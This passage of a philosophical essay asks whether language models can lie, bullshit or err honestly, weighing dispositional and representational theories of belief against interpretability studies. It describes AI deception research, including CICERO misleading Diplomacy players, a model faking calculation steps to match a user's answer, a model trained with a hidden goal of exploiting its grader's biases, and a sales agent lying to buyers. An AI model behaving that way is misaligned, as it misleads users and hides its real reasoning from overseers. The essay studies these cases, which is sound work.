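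A model can get the long question wrong and the shorter one right without lying. Suppose it can't trace a chain of 40 people in one step, so it relies on the rule of thumb that people on the same list are probably connected. It will tend to answer "yes" and get many broken chains wrong, then answer the shorter question correctly because it can trace that chain. Both scores will be high, but the model has made an honest error or a guess. A bookkeeper who gets a long sum wrong and then adds two of the figures correctly has not lied about the total. The follow-up also comes after the original answer, so the model may have formed the belief only when it considered the shorter chain.

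Another of their experiments supports this reading. They added a message in which the user claimed to have a strong intuition that a path existed. The two models they tested became more inclined to say that chains were complete, but the behaviour score barely changed. If the contradictions were lies, an incentive to lie should produce more of them. Difficulty predicts the contradictions much better and, unlike an incentive to lie, isn't a reason to discount an answer.

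### Whether a belief survives an argument

Schwitzgebel's last condition is that a belief should be fairly stable unless the model gets evidence against it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested this with five propositions that hardly anyone gives up: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is not flat, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, and Barcelona is not the capital of Spain. They count a model as committed to a proposition if it endorses it, gives reasons for it and draws conclusions from it.

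They then argued with the model without offering any evidence about the proposition. In some of their 20 strategies, they appealed to friendship and trust. In others, they pressed the model to admit that it only repeats its training data, then used that admission to ask how it could be sure of anything. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

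All eight models from October 2025 gave way on at least one proposition, typically within three to eight turns. Their eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, often resisted the appeals to friendship and held out longer, but Sokol and colleagues eventually found an argument that worked on each one. The researchers conclude that models did not treat these propositions as fixed points.

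The results give little indication of how strong the tendency to give way is. Each model went through each dialogue five times, and one lapse in any run counted as giving way. Sokol and colleagues don't report how often models gave way, or how often they endorsed the falsehood rather than suspending judgement. They also didn't try the arguments on people. A dispositionalist should not demand that a belief survive every conversation, since few human beliefs would.

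The lapses also have two possible explanations. When DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote that the Earth is flat after a plea to be vulnerable and take a risk, it may have lost a belief that was never firm. Or it may have kept the belief and said what the user wanted to hear, which would be a lie. Sokol and colleagues discouraged role play and excluded explicitly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model might accommodate the user without saying so. If we follow the excuse rule and discount answers given under this kind of pressure, we can't also use them to show that the belief was unstable. A neutral task later in the same conversation, such as planning a flight across the Pacific, would be a better guide to what the model believed.

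### Whether models connect asserting with believing

A speaker who lies presents herself as believing what she says. Zheng and colleagues showed, in experiments on Moore's paradox, that models distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud. The researchers also investigated whether models use the connection between asserting something and presenting oneself as believing it when they reason about speakers. They stipulated what a fictional character called Robin believes and did not measure what the model itself believes.

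In one case, Robin has seen inspection results showing that a glass walkway is safe, but she can't bring herself to believe it. Zheng and colleagues asked the models how likely she was to say each of four things, including "it is safe" and "it is safe, but I don't believe that it is". Nearly all of the models predicted that she would say it was not safe. They seemed to follow the rule that people should assert only what they believe, even when the evidence contradicts it.

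The experimenters then reversed the task by telling the models that Robin had said the odd sentence and asking which of 12 situations she was likely to be in. A model that reasoned from its own idea of a speaker would have excluded every situation in which it thought she wouldn't say the sentence. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted between 27% and 58% of those situations, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2% and 34%. The models often recited the philosophy in their reasoning, and Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts.

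So models have some, but not all, of the tendencies of someone who understands that assertion expresses belief. Schwitzgebel would count this as another in-between case. The missing tendencies make a model's good judgement about Robin weaker evidence that the model treats its own "yes" to a buyer as an expression of belief. They don't show that a model can't lie, since a child can lie before being able to work out what an odd sentence reveals about the person who said it.

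### Defining deception by its effects

Given these difficulties, some researchers prefer to define deception without referring to the model's beliefs. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define it as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals, although they think there are good arguments that some systems do. One of their examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, and which misled people in ways that helped it win. After a ten-minute breakdown, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

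By this definition, the trained shop assistant deceives buyers. Its false answers are systematic, they leave buyers with false beliefs, and training rewarded those answers for satisfying buyers. A regulator who wants to protect buyers might not need to know more.

However, the definition puts lies and systematic bullshit in the same category, because it applies equally to an assistant that conceals what it has read and one that never consults the table. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, try to keep bullshit separate. They say that deception benefits the system through a reliable pattern that training has reinforced, whereas any benefit from bullshit is incidental. This distinction is useful but differs from Frankfurt's, since his advertisers bullshit reliably and profitably and would count as deceivers under the survey's definition.

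Chen and colleagues' definition also relies on belief. It requires that the system benefit from what the listener does, that the listener act reasonably on what he believes, and that his belief conflict with the system's own. The last condition excludes a system that passes on its own mistake, but to apply it we have to know what the system believes.

Whether a false answer is a lie also affects how to prevent the next one. If the assistant misread its table, it needs to read more accurately. If it ignored the table, it needs a reason to consult it. If it hid what it had read, making both of these improvements would not stop it from doing so again.

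### How dispositionalism meets the three requirements

Dispositionalists can meet the independence requirement if the assistant shows what it believes when it has no reason to mislead anyone. They can identify those situations by varying the incentives, without first deciding which statements are lies, and MASK shows that this is practical. They can't meet the requirement for an assistant that has an incentive to please in every conversation. Also, if an assistant's dispositions only partly match those of a believer, it remains partly unsettled whether the assistant has the belief that a lie requires.

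The guidance requirement is harder. Schwitzgebel points out that a disposition can explain an event, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. A dispositionalist can similarly say that the assistant hid the specification sheet because it believed the phone lacked 5G. But a fragile glass may also come apart because someone cut it with a diamond saw, and we have to look at how it came apart to know which happened. Likewise, an assistant may have every tendency that goes with believing the phone lacks 5G and still say "yes" from an unrelated habit. If the belief makes a difference elsewhere in the sales talk, that is some evidence that it was guiding the assistant. But the pattern of dispositions doesn't settle whether the belief played a part in the word "yes", which the assistant would have said anyway.

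To meet the bearer requirement, a dispositional account must specify whose dispositions count, because the network, the conversation and the salesman character may each have different ones. In MASK, the neutral questions come with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", while the pressure prompts often give the model another role. The belief may then belong to the helpful assistant and the false statement to a press officer. Wu and colleagues avoid this by asking both questions in one conversation, but the first answer can then influence the second.

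## Belief as an internal representation that gets used

The assistant's "yes" could have come from its belief about the phone or from an unrelated habit, depending on what happened inside the network as it wrote the word. Representationalists think a belief is itself an internal representation that is used in a certain way, such as in making inferences and decisions.

### Storing a belief and calling it up

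The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the idea with Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then doesn't think about it for several days. While watching a video about molluscs with a daughter, Kai remembers the fact and tells her. It seems natural to say that Kai stored something that later helped cause the remark.

According to Jerry Fodor's theory, Kai stored a sentence in an inner language of thought, which the mind processes by rules, much as a spreadsheet program processes numbers. A robot might store a line of machine code meaning that water is H2O, and it would believe this if it called up the line whenever the composition of water mattered. Philosophers say that such a sentence is in the "belief box", and that the same sentence in the "desire box" would be a desire. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, explain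 that the boxes stand for different attitudes to the same content, and that the theory doesn't require all beliefs to be stored in one place.

Representationalists don't have to accept inner sentences either. Some think beliefs are more like maps, and others think they are patterns of activity in a network. Fred Dretske emphasises what a representation is for. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down and away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets' function is to indicate where the safe water is, and they would indicate it wrongly if someone moved the bacteria to the southern hemisphere. Dretske doesn't think bacteria have beliefs, but his account shows how a representation can be mistaken. Similarly, when an assistant misreads its table, the state whose function is to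 track whether the phone has 5G is wrong.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the difference between storing a belief and accessing it to answer one of Schwitzgebel's arguments for dispositionalism. A woman reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, sets off towards it anyway, and remembers the email only as she approaches the bridge. Schwitzgebel thinks she is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she stored the belief but failed to access it. They also think people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another. David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel.

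On this view, an assistant that sometimes enters "5G" in the warehouse form and sometimes "no 5G" may have stored two conflicting representations, or it may have one that it only sometimes accesses. A dispositionalist can describe the mixed behaviour, but this view adds two possible explanations of it, which call for different repairs.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish what someone has stored from what she could work out. A person who has stored that there are eight planets may never have considered whether there are fewer than 127, and they predict that she would take longer to judge the claim about 127. Suppose the shop's table describes the cheapest phone as "4G only". An assistant that hasn't inferred from this that the phone lacks 5G does not yet believe that it does. If the assistant says the phone has 5G without considering whether that is true, it is bullshitting, not lying.

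### What would count as a belief in a language model

Storage and access have fairly concrete counterparts in a language model. The network computes its activations one layer at a time, and a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the table is in the prompt, the row for the cheapest phone has its own activations. The entry can affect the answer only if attention carries information from that row, directly or through other tokens, to where the model writes "yes".

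Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs in these activations. Economists can find out how likely a person thinks it is to rain by paying her more for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. However, researchers can read and alter every number in the network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

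A representation meets the accuracy criterion if it is mostly right about things the model should know. For example, a probe that reads it should output "true" for "Paris is the capital of France" and "false" for "Penguins can fly". Researchers require this because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. But they can only check accuracy on settled questions, where truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. A probe that tracks one of those properties instead of truth would also pass. Some early probes that looked accurate failed on sentences containing "not".

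Coherence requires related representations to fit together. If the model represents the cup as being to the right of the dog, it should represent the dog as being to the left of the cup. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't give a high probability to both "the number is even" and "the number is odd". But falsehoods can be coherent too. For example, a representation of what the shop's salesman would say might mark "the phone has 5G" as true, "the phone lacks 5G" as false, and "the phone has 5G and a good camera" as true.

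Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects. A probe trained on sentences about cities will work in the shop only if the network represents truth in the same way for phones. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for the researcher's convenience. A network that tracked truth differently in each domain would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. Uniformity isn't sufficient either, since a network might also have a uniform representation of how confident a sentence sounds.

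Finally, the model must tend to use the representation as a belief when it decides what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it recommends the newspaper. The changed answer would be evidence that the model uses the representation. But models also use many representations that aren't beliefs. For instance, they represent whether a noun is plural and use this to choose between "is" and "are". A probe might also find a representation that is accurate, coherent and uniform but that the rest of the network doesn't use. The probe would then be informative about the world but not about what the model believes.

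It is especially hard to test whether a lying model uses a representation as a belief. Researchers usually check whether a model does worse when they corrupt the representation. But as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a deceiver as much as they help an honest speaker. If a model always says the opposite of what it believes, corrupting its beliefs will make more of its answers correct. A researcher who counted correct answers would see an improvement and might conclude that the representation she corrupted wasn't the model's belief.

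### Which attitude the model has

A researcher also has to identify what the model represents and what attitude it takes toward that content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding active concepts isn't enough. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The concepts of the phone and 5G would be active in the assistant whether it represented the phone as having 5G or as lacking it. Even if a probe clearly detected "the phone has 5G", the assistant might believe it, be supposing it for the sake of argument, or want the buyer to believe it.

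Chalmers sets interpretability researchers the goal of "thought logging", or recording a system's most relevant attitudes over time. The log of a lying assistant might show that it believed the phone lacked 5G, wanted the sale, and expected a "yes" to secure it. This would help greatly but might not be enough to distinguish a lie from bullshit, because another assistant could have the same attitudes and say "yes" from habit. The log would also have to record which attitudes caused the answer.

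Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, builds causes into the definition. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have real beliefs and desires, he defines less demanding versions, called g-beliefs and g-desires. A g-belief that p and a g-desire for q are states that meet two conditions:

1. Together they have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is the case.
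2. They can combine with other states of the same kinds, so that the same g-desire with a different g-belief, or the same g-belief with a different g-desire, causes different behaviour.

A state has this function if it exists because a designer intended it to work this way, or because working this way was useful in training. A thermostat qualifies, though its g-beliefs and g-desires can only be about temperature. An animal's alarm call doesn't qualify if it always triggers flight, because what it indicates can't be separated from what it prompts.

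On Thormann's definition, the assistant strategically deceives the buyer if three things are true. Its behaviour must cause the buyer to believe falsely that the phone has 5G. The assistant must g-believe that the phone lacks 5G. And it must behave this way because it g-desires that the buyer believe the phone has 5G and g-believes that this behaviour will make him believe it.

Thormann's main argument for looking inside the model is that definitions based only on behaviour count honest errors as deception. He imagines a model that has wrongly learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. It tells a user that the emoji exists and supports this with a link. The user ends up with a false belief, and convincing her may even serve the model's goal of pleasing its users, but the model answered in line with what it represented as true. His definition of deception also excludes a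 trained reflex of agreeing with everybody, since a reflex doesn't involve wanting the listener to believe anything in particular.

However, the definition only requires the g-belief that the phone lacks 5G to be present, whereas the g-desire about the buyer's belief and the g-belief about how to cause that belief must produce the behaviour. Louise, the umbrella seller, would therefore count as a strategic deceiver whether or not her belief about the weather affected what she said. So Thormann's definition distinguishes a calculating speaker from one who speaks by reflex, but it doesn't distinguish a pure lie from a lie that is also bullshit.

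### Changing the representation

Representationalists can distinguish a lie, bullshit, and an honest error by what causes the "yes". In a lie, the network represents the phone as lacking 5G and uses this representation to produce the false answer or the talk that supports it. In bullshit, the network either has no representation of whether the phone has 5G or has one that it doesn't use. In an honest error, the network reports its representation, but the representation is wrong.

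A researcher could find out which of these happened by reversing the representation while the assistant talks to the buyer, without changing the table.

| What the network has | What a reversal should do |
|---|---|
| "Lacks 5G", which it reads in order to lie | The "yes" may stay, but the assistant stops steering the buyer away from the specification sheet |
| "Lacks 5G", which it doesn't read | Neither the answer nor the sales talk changes |
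| No representation either way | There is nothing to reverse |
| "Has 5G", by mistake | "Yes" becomes "no" |

Editing the table is a cruder test than changing the assistant's representation of the phone, because the edit affects everything that depends on the entry. Training might have taught the assistant to withhold the specification sheet whenever a row contains the word "no", even if it doesn't represent what the "no" refers to. Its behavior would then change after an edit to the table, but not after a change to its representation of the phone.

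If the assistant has no representation to reverse, the researcher could add one that the phone lacks 5G. If the assistant then says "no", it was making up its earlier answer because it lacked the information. If it still says "yes" and nothing else changes, it would probably have ignored such a representation even if it had already had one.

Anthropic's researchers have made this kind of change with simpler questions. In one example from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The model first activated features (patterns of activity that researchers can link to a concept) for Texas, then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". So the model had been using the intermediate step, not just recalling a memorised answer.

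### General use and use on one occasion

The ambiguity of the word "use" matters for bullshit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a representation must be "deployed, or apt to be deployed" as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein require a model to tend to use it. Neither requires the model to use the representation every time it is relevant.

If a representation had to be used on every occasion to count as a belief, nobody could bullshit about something they knew. A seller who has learned every specification but says "yes" to all his customers would stop believing the phone lacked 5G whenever a sale began and believe it again afterwards, which is hard to accept. Kai believed that snails were hermaphrodites even on days when snails never came up, and would still have believed it after an absent-minded remark about a "male snail". So general use of a representation must be enough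 for belief, and we need a separate test of whether the speaker used the belief on a particular occasion.

Chalmers's distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes partly addresses this. A dispositional belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, is one a person has even while asleep, while an occurrent belief is active at the moment. Chalmers suggests that a network would encode the first in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the second in its activations. The entry in the shop's table doesn't fit this neatly, because the assistant reads it from the prompt and holds it in activations from the start. More importantly, a belief can be active without affecting what is said. A human seller might think "it doesn't have 5G" while saying "yes" out of habit. A probe could detect that thought without showing that it influenced his answer.

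Someone who says something false while holding an unused true belief isn't always lying. Suppose the driver who forgot about the bridge tells her passenger on the way that it is open. She has a stored belief that it is closed, but we would say that she was mistaken, because another belief, that her usual route is fine, guided what she said. The habitual seller has no comparable belief that the phone has 5G. A researcher who finds that an assistant has an unused representation of the missing 5G should therefore also look for what produced its "yes". If a conflicting representation that the phone has 5G produced it, the assistant made something closer to an honest error.

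Researchers can test whether a representation influenced a particular answer more easily in a language model than in a person, because they can return the model to exactly the state it was in before it answered, change one thing and run it again. They can also see the probability of each possible token, not just the one the model produced. If altering the representation lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 80%, the representation had an influence, even though the assistant would still usually say "yes".

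But the test can miss an influence when two causes are each strong enough alone. If the assistant has both a habit of saying "yes" and a plan to conceal the missing 5G, removing the plan may leave the answer unchanged. The two causes can also be very unequal. Anthropic studied a version of Claude with the hidden goal of satisfying the biases of the automated system that scored its answers, including a bias towards chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". This answer came mostly from a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. The features representing the biases contributed only a little, but when the researchers suppressed them, the answer changed to "vegetables". A belief about 5G might likewise contribute little to a "yes" and still make the difference, so guidance probably comes in degrees.

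### How a model produces a lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) traced what happens inside a model told to lie. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and found similar results with a small Qwen model. In a typical prompt, they told the model to lie and then asked for the capital of Australia.

Before a chat model starts its reply, it processes a few formatting markers that have no content. Huan and colleagues looked at which word the network would have produced if it had stopped at an intermediate layer. Wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" already appeared at these markers.

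They then switched off parts of the network and averaged the effects over 200 examples. Information about the subject of the question reached the markers around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie reached them around layers 11 and 12. The combined result reached the last position before the answer around layer 13. Blocking any of these steps made the model worse at lying, and disabling early processing at the markers often made it tell the truth. They did not find the same pattern when the model answered honestly.

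Lying also depended on a small fraction of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Huan and colleagues selected questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when honest and falsely when told to lie. Switching off 12 heads reduced false answers to about the rate of its ordinary errors. In a longer reply, the unaltered model described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads switched off, it described him as the founder of Amazon, even though it was still instructed to make something up.

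This shows that the model had the truth available and that its lies depended on particular parts of the network. It is weaker evidence that the model used the truth to produce the lies, because switching off a habit that overrode its knowledge would also have restored the right answer. The model's reliable avoidance of "Canberra" is some indirect evidence that it did use the truth. A model that picked an Australian city without regard to the facts should sometimes have said "Canberra", especially since that was its usual answer, so the model probably had to represent which answer was right in order to avoid it. A direct test would be to change the model's representation of the capital to Sydney and see whether it started to avoid "Sydney".

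Huan and colleagues also compared the network's internal states for true answers, honest mistakes and lies. The three groups separated, more clearly in the later layers, and the mistakes were generally closer to the true answers than the lies were. We should expect this if the network produces sincere mistakes in much the same way as sincere truths. However, the network was also given a different instruction when it lied, which could account for part of the separation.

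A model that lies when told to isn't misleading the person who told it to. The experiment most like the phone shop had a sales agent describe a product with known strengths and weaknesses to a simulated buyer over three rounds of conversation. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations under instructions to lie and under instructions to be honest, then shifted the agent's activations in the honest direction. The agent became more honest and sold less, but it lost fewer sales for the same gain in honesty than when they only changed its instructions. This suggests that instructed lies and sales patter rely on some of the same internal processes. It might also mean that the shift made the agent more cautious about everything it said.

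Thormann finds a similar gap in an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2024). In the last layers of models told to lie, the activations for true statements resembled those normally seen for false ones, and vice versa. When the researchers replaced these activations with ones from honest runs, the models answered honestly. Thormann thinks it is still unclear whether the models lied because they represented that the lie would give the listener a false belief. He proposes training a probe to recognise when another agent acquires a false belief, checking whether the probe responds as a model finishes a deceptive answer, and then disrupting the representation the probe detects. If the model became worse at deceiving, that representation would have been part of how it deceived.

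### Explanations with no calculation behind them

Anthropic reports what may be the best internal evidence of bullshitting. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to explain several calculations step by step. When it needed the square root of 0.64, its activations showed it working out the square root of 64, as its explanation implied. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute, it gave an answer and claimed to have run a calculation. The researchers found "no evidence at all" that it had, and described this as bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

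The model seems to have had no belief about the cosine, so the number in its reply is bullshit. Finding no calculation doesn't show whether its claim to have run one is a lie or also bullshit. The claim is a lie if the model represented that it had not run a calculation, and bullshit if it didn't represent whether it had.

In a third case, the user also said he had worked out the answer by hand and gave his result. The model worked backwards from that result, choosing an intermediate step that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the explanation changed to match. The explanation of the square root, by contrast, kept arriving at the correct result. Like Frankfurt's bullshitter, who also fakes the context around a claim, the model faked the steps of an argument to fit the user's number, regardless of whether that number was right.

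Showing that a model is bullshitting is generally harder than showing that it is lying, because researchers have to rule out every route by which the belief could have shaped the statement, rather than find just one. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The model could, for instance, have improved its guess slightly by using the fact that cosines are often close to 1 or −1, without the researchers seeing it.

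### Representations that compete for the answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) changed representations directly and observed how this affected the models' conclusions. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and added false claims such as "The capital of France is New York". While the model reasoned about its answer, they copied its internal states, one at a time, into a separate run, where each state replaced the x in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the resulting text mentioned Paris, they counted that state as containing Paris.

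They call the proportion of states that contain an answer its belief dominance. The table below gives the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one, for two models and 300 questions. A positive number means the true answer was more prominent.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention, such as "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
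| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an order to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The researchers then strengthened the answer the model had not chosen by adding a state that contained it to later steps of the reasoning. This raised that answer's score relative to its rival's in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Adding noise or an unrelated representation had no similar effect. So representations that form during reasoning help determine what a model concludes.

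It is less clear that these representations are beliefs in the sense that lying requires. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as what guides the response, which is "not necessarily what the model holds to be true". Suppose a model follows an order to treat the user as authoritative and answers "New York". If a representation of New York as the capital guided that answer, this definition implies that the model believes it. By the same standard, a liar concentrating on his cover story believes it. Their measure also detects the concept of Paris, not the claim that Paris is the capital of France. In the shop example, we would need a way to tell "has 5G" from "lacks 5G" and evidence of which one the assistant takes to be true.

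### Whether there is a separate representation to find

A familiar objection to representationalism is that beliefs may not be separate items. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, accuses representationalists of mistaking a cartoon sketch of the mind for its real structure. One of his complaints is that they must specify exactly which representations cause each action. When Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, she might be acting on the belief that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer on its lower shelf, that nobody drank the last bottles this afternoon, or any of perhaps a billion similar beliefs. It seems unlikely that there is a fact about exactly which ones were active.

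The objection looks stronger for neural networks, where information about the phone may be spread across thousands of numbers that also encode its price and colour. Smolin and Wilder could predict capable models' answers from a single degree of belief without locating anything inside the models. A dispositionalist would say that there is no further belief inside the models to find.

Representationalists can reply that a spread-out representation is still a representation. A direction in a network's activations typically involves many numbers, yet researchers can shift the activations along it and observe the results. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view also allows for beliefs in many separate stores. Representationalism requires some change that reverses how the network represents the phone's 5G and leaves most other things as they were.

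We can also classify the assistant's "yes" without determining which of many possible contents the network represents. It might represent that the phone lacks 5G, that it is 4G only, or that its modem is too old. A "yes" that concealed any of these would be a lie for much the same reason, and a researcher can alter these representations together.

The reply could still be wrong about real networks. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else on the map. If beliefs are like maps, reversing the network's belief that the phone lacks 5G might similarly change how it represents the phone's age and quality. The assistant might then change its sales talk because it now thought the phone was newer. If every way of removing "no 5G" disrupted much of what the network represented about the phone, there might be no fact about what that belief contributed on its own. The representationalist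 would then be unable to distinguish a lie from a lie that is also bullshit, although the assistant might still have a belief in the looser sense that Herrmann and Levinstein allow.

### How representationalism meets the three requirements

Representationalism meets the independence requirement if researchers can identify the representation without relying on the disputed "yes", which they can do by testing it on settled facts and on tasks with no sale at stake. It also distinguishes two networks that always produce the same output but represent the phone differently, whereas interpretationists have to treat them alike. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' definition fails the independence requirement because it counts whatever guides a statement as a belief.

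Representationalism does best on the guidance requirement. Whether the assistant used its "no 5G" representation when it answered is a fact about a particular run of the network, and researchers can investigate it by reversing that representation. Such use may be a matter of degree, and backup causes may hide it. Experiments so far have found mechanisms that lies depend on and representations that shape answers, but they have not shown that a model's belief that something is false contributes to its unprompted claim that it is true.

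Representationalism does not by itself meet the bearer requirement, because none of the four criteria specifies whose belief a representation is. Zhu and colleagues (2025), whom Thormann cites, found that models also represent what characters in a story believe, so a network could represent the phone as lacking 5G and the salesman as believing it has 5G. Steering doesn't establish whose belief it is either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites work in which shifting activations along a "truth" direction made models more truthful. Such a shift might make the same speaker more honest or replace the salesman with a more honest character.

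## Whether the belief belongs to the network, the conversation or the character

Suppose a user tells a chatbot to play a medieval astronomer and then asks how the heavens move. The chatbot answers that the sun circles the earth, though without the instruction it would have said that the earth circles the sun. If a human actor said the same thing on stage, we would know which beliefs were his own, because he has a life outside the play. A language model has no obvious counterpart to the actor. The same network speaks as the astronomer, a salesman and the default assistant, and one of them may sincerely say what another would deny.

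The astronomer's answer is a lie only if whoever gives it believes it is false. So we have to work out what in the system could both make statements and hold beliefs.

### The network, the conversation and the persona

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users do not talk to the trained network, although it is the most obvious candidate for having the belief. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out his reasons in *Where is the Mind?*. The network is an abstract mathematical function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. A user isn't talking to a particular machine either, because one chip may process many conversations at once, and one conversation may pass from a server in New York to another in Texas.

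Chalmers thinks that users talk to a "thread", which is tied to a single conversation and its memory. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes passages in which he says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief, and he doesn't claim that threads have beliefs in the full sense. The standard for quasi-belief is easy to meet, and even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs about the flat's shape.

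Goldstein and Lederman also assign beliefs, in the full sense, to conversations. In his comment on pauldfr, Goldstein suspects that much of the talk about personas comes from "a misguided attempt to find a single set of beliefs and desires" for the whole model. If each conversation has its own beliefs, the astronomer's beliefs in one don't have to be consistent with the assistant's in another.

Beckmann and Butlin support attributing beliefs to the conversation by pointing to the attention mechanism, which retrieves intermediate results that the model has stored for earlier tokens. When Claude was asked to rhyme with "grab it", it activated a feature for "rabbit" before it began the line, and the stored feature then steered the words leading up to "rabbit". So a conversation carries forward something like beliefs and intentions, as well as a transcript. Nothing similar passes between separate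 conversations.

This leads Beckmann and Butlin to disagree with Chalmers about services that switch models partway through a conversation. The new model can't use the old one's stored results, so it reads the transcript and computes its own. Chalmers counts one speaker in the whole exchange, while Beckmann and Butlin count two. Suppose the first model tells a buyer that a phone has 5G, knowing that it doesn't, and the second reads this in the transcript, believes it and repeats it. If there are two speakers, the first lied and the second made an honest error.

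The last candidate is the persona, which Beckmann and Butlin define as a stable profile of values and traits that recurs across conversations. They distinguish it from a role that a model plays on top of its current persona. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed deeper into the character does not. They think the evidence is strongest for the assistant persona and an "evil" persona, and weaker for one that claims to be conscious.

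On one view they consider, a mind is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active. On another, it is the machinery behind a persona wherever that persona appears, so every conversation with the assistant is with the same mind. They don't choose between these views and the view that each conversation has one mind throughout. They acknowledge that splitting a conversation by persona has an awkward consequence, because a persona that takes over halfway starts with access to the previous persona's beliefs and plans. If the assistant reads "no 5G" and then drifts into another persona, the new persona can lie about an entry it never read.

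### Playing a character or being one

Murray Shanahan and his colleagues argued in 2023 that a dialogue agent plays characters without sharing their mental states. We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without saying that the actor made that mistake. Berger and Dung, in *Mask or Mind?*, describe how Shanahan's group applied this to deception. The group imagined a chatbot with a malicious prompt to sell cars for more than they are worth, and supposed that the network's weights encode the true values. On their view, the belief and the intention to deceive belong to the crooked salesman whom the model plays. They call it "role play all the way down" because the model, unlike a human actor, has no beliefs or aims of its own behind the part.

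Berger and Dung compare this with other accounts that people tend to run together:

- On the parrot view, which they include as a contrast, the model repeats patterns of words, and it is misleading to describe either the model or a character as believing anything.
- On the simulator view, which is how they read Shanahan's 2023 paper, it is useful to describe the character as having beliefs, but the model is only predicting tokens.
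- On the persona selection view, training on text teaches the network to represent many characters and their beliefs, and later training makes it favour the assistant. Whether the network has beliefs of its own is left open.
- On the situational view, the model sometimes plays a part and sometimes acts on its own beliefs. Berger and Dung find this view implicit in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

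These views differ on whether the default assistant is just another role the model plays. Chalmers says that Claude "realizes" the assistant, meaning that it has the assistant's (quasi-)beliefs and does not merely act them out. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* reports the researcher Jack Lindsey's reply that the same model will write "I was born in 1917" if a transcript contains a turn for John F. Kennedy, and that it would be odd to say the model realizes Kennedy. The essay answers that the assistant fits the model's circumstances better than Kennedy does. A model that takes itself to be Kennedy can't telephone his wife and is strangely fluent in every programming language, whereas one that takes itself to be an AI assistant will find the users and software tools it expects.

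Berger and Dung draw on Chalmers's suggestion that the difference depends on how persistent the character is. If a model never dropped the astronomer character, whatever anyone asked, calling this role-play would no longer help predict what it did. They add that nobody has established how much persistence is enough, and that a representationalist could still find a difference inside the network.

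### Five verdicts on the medieval astronomer

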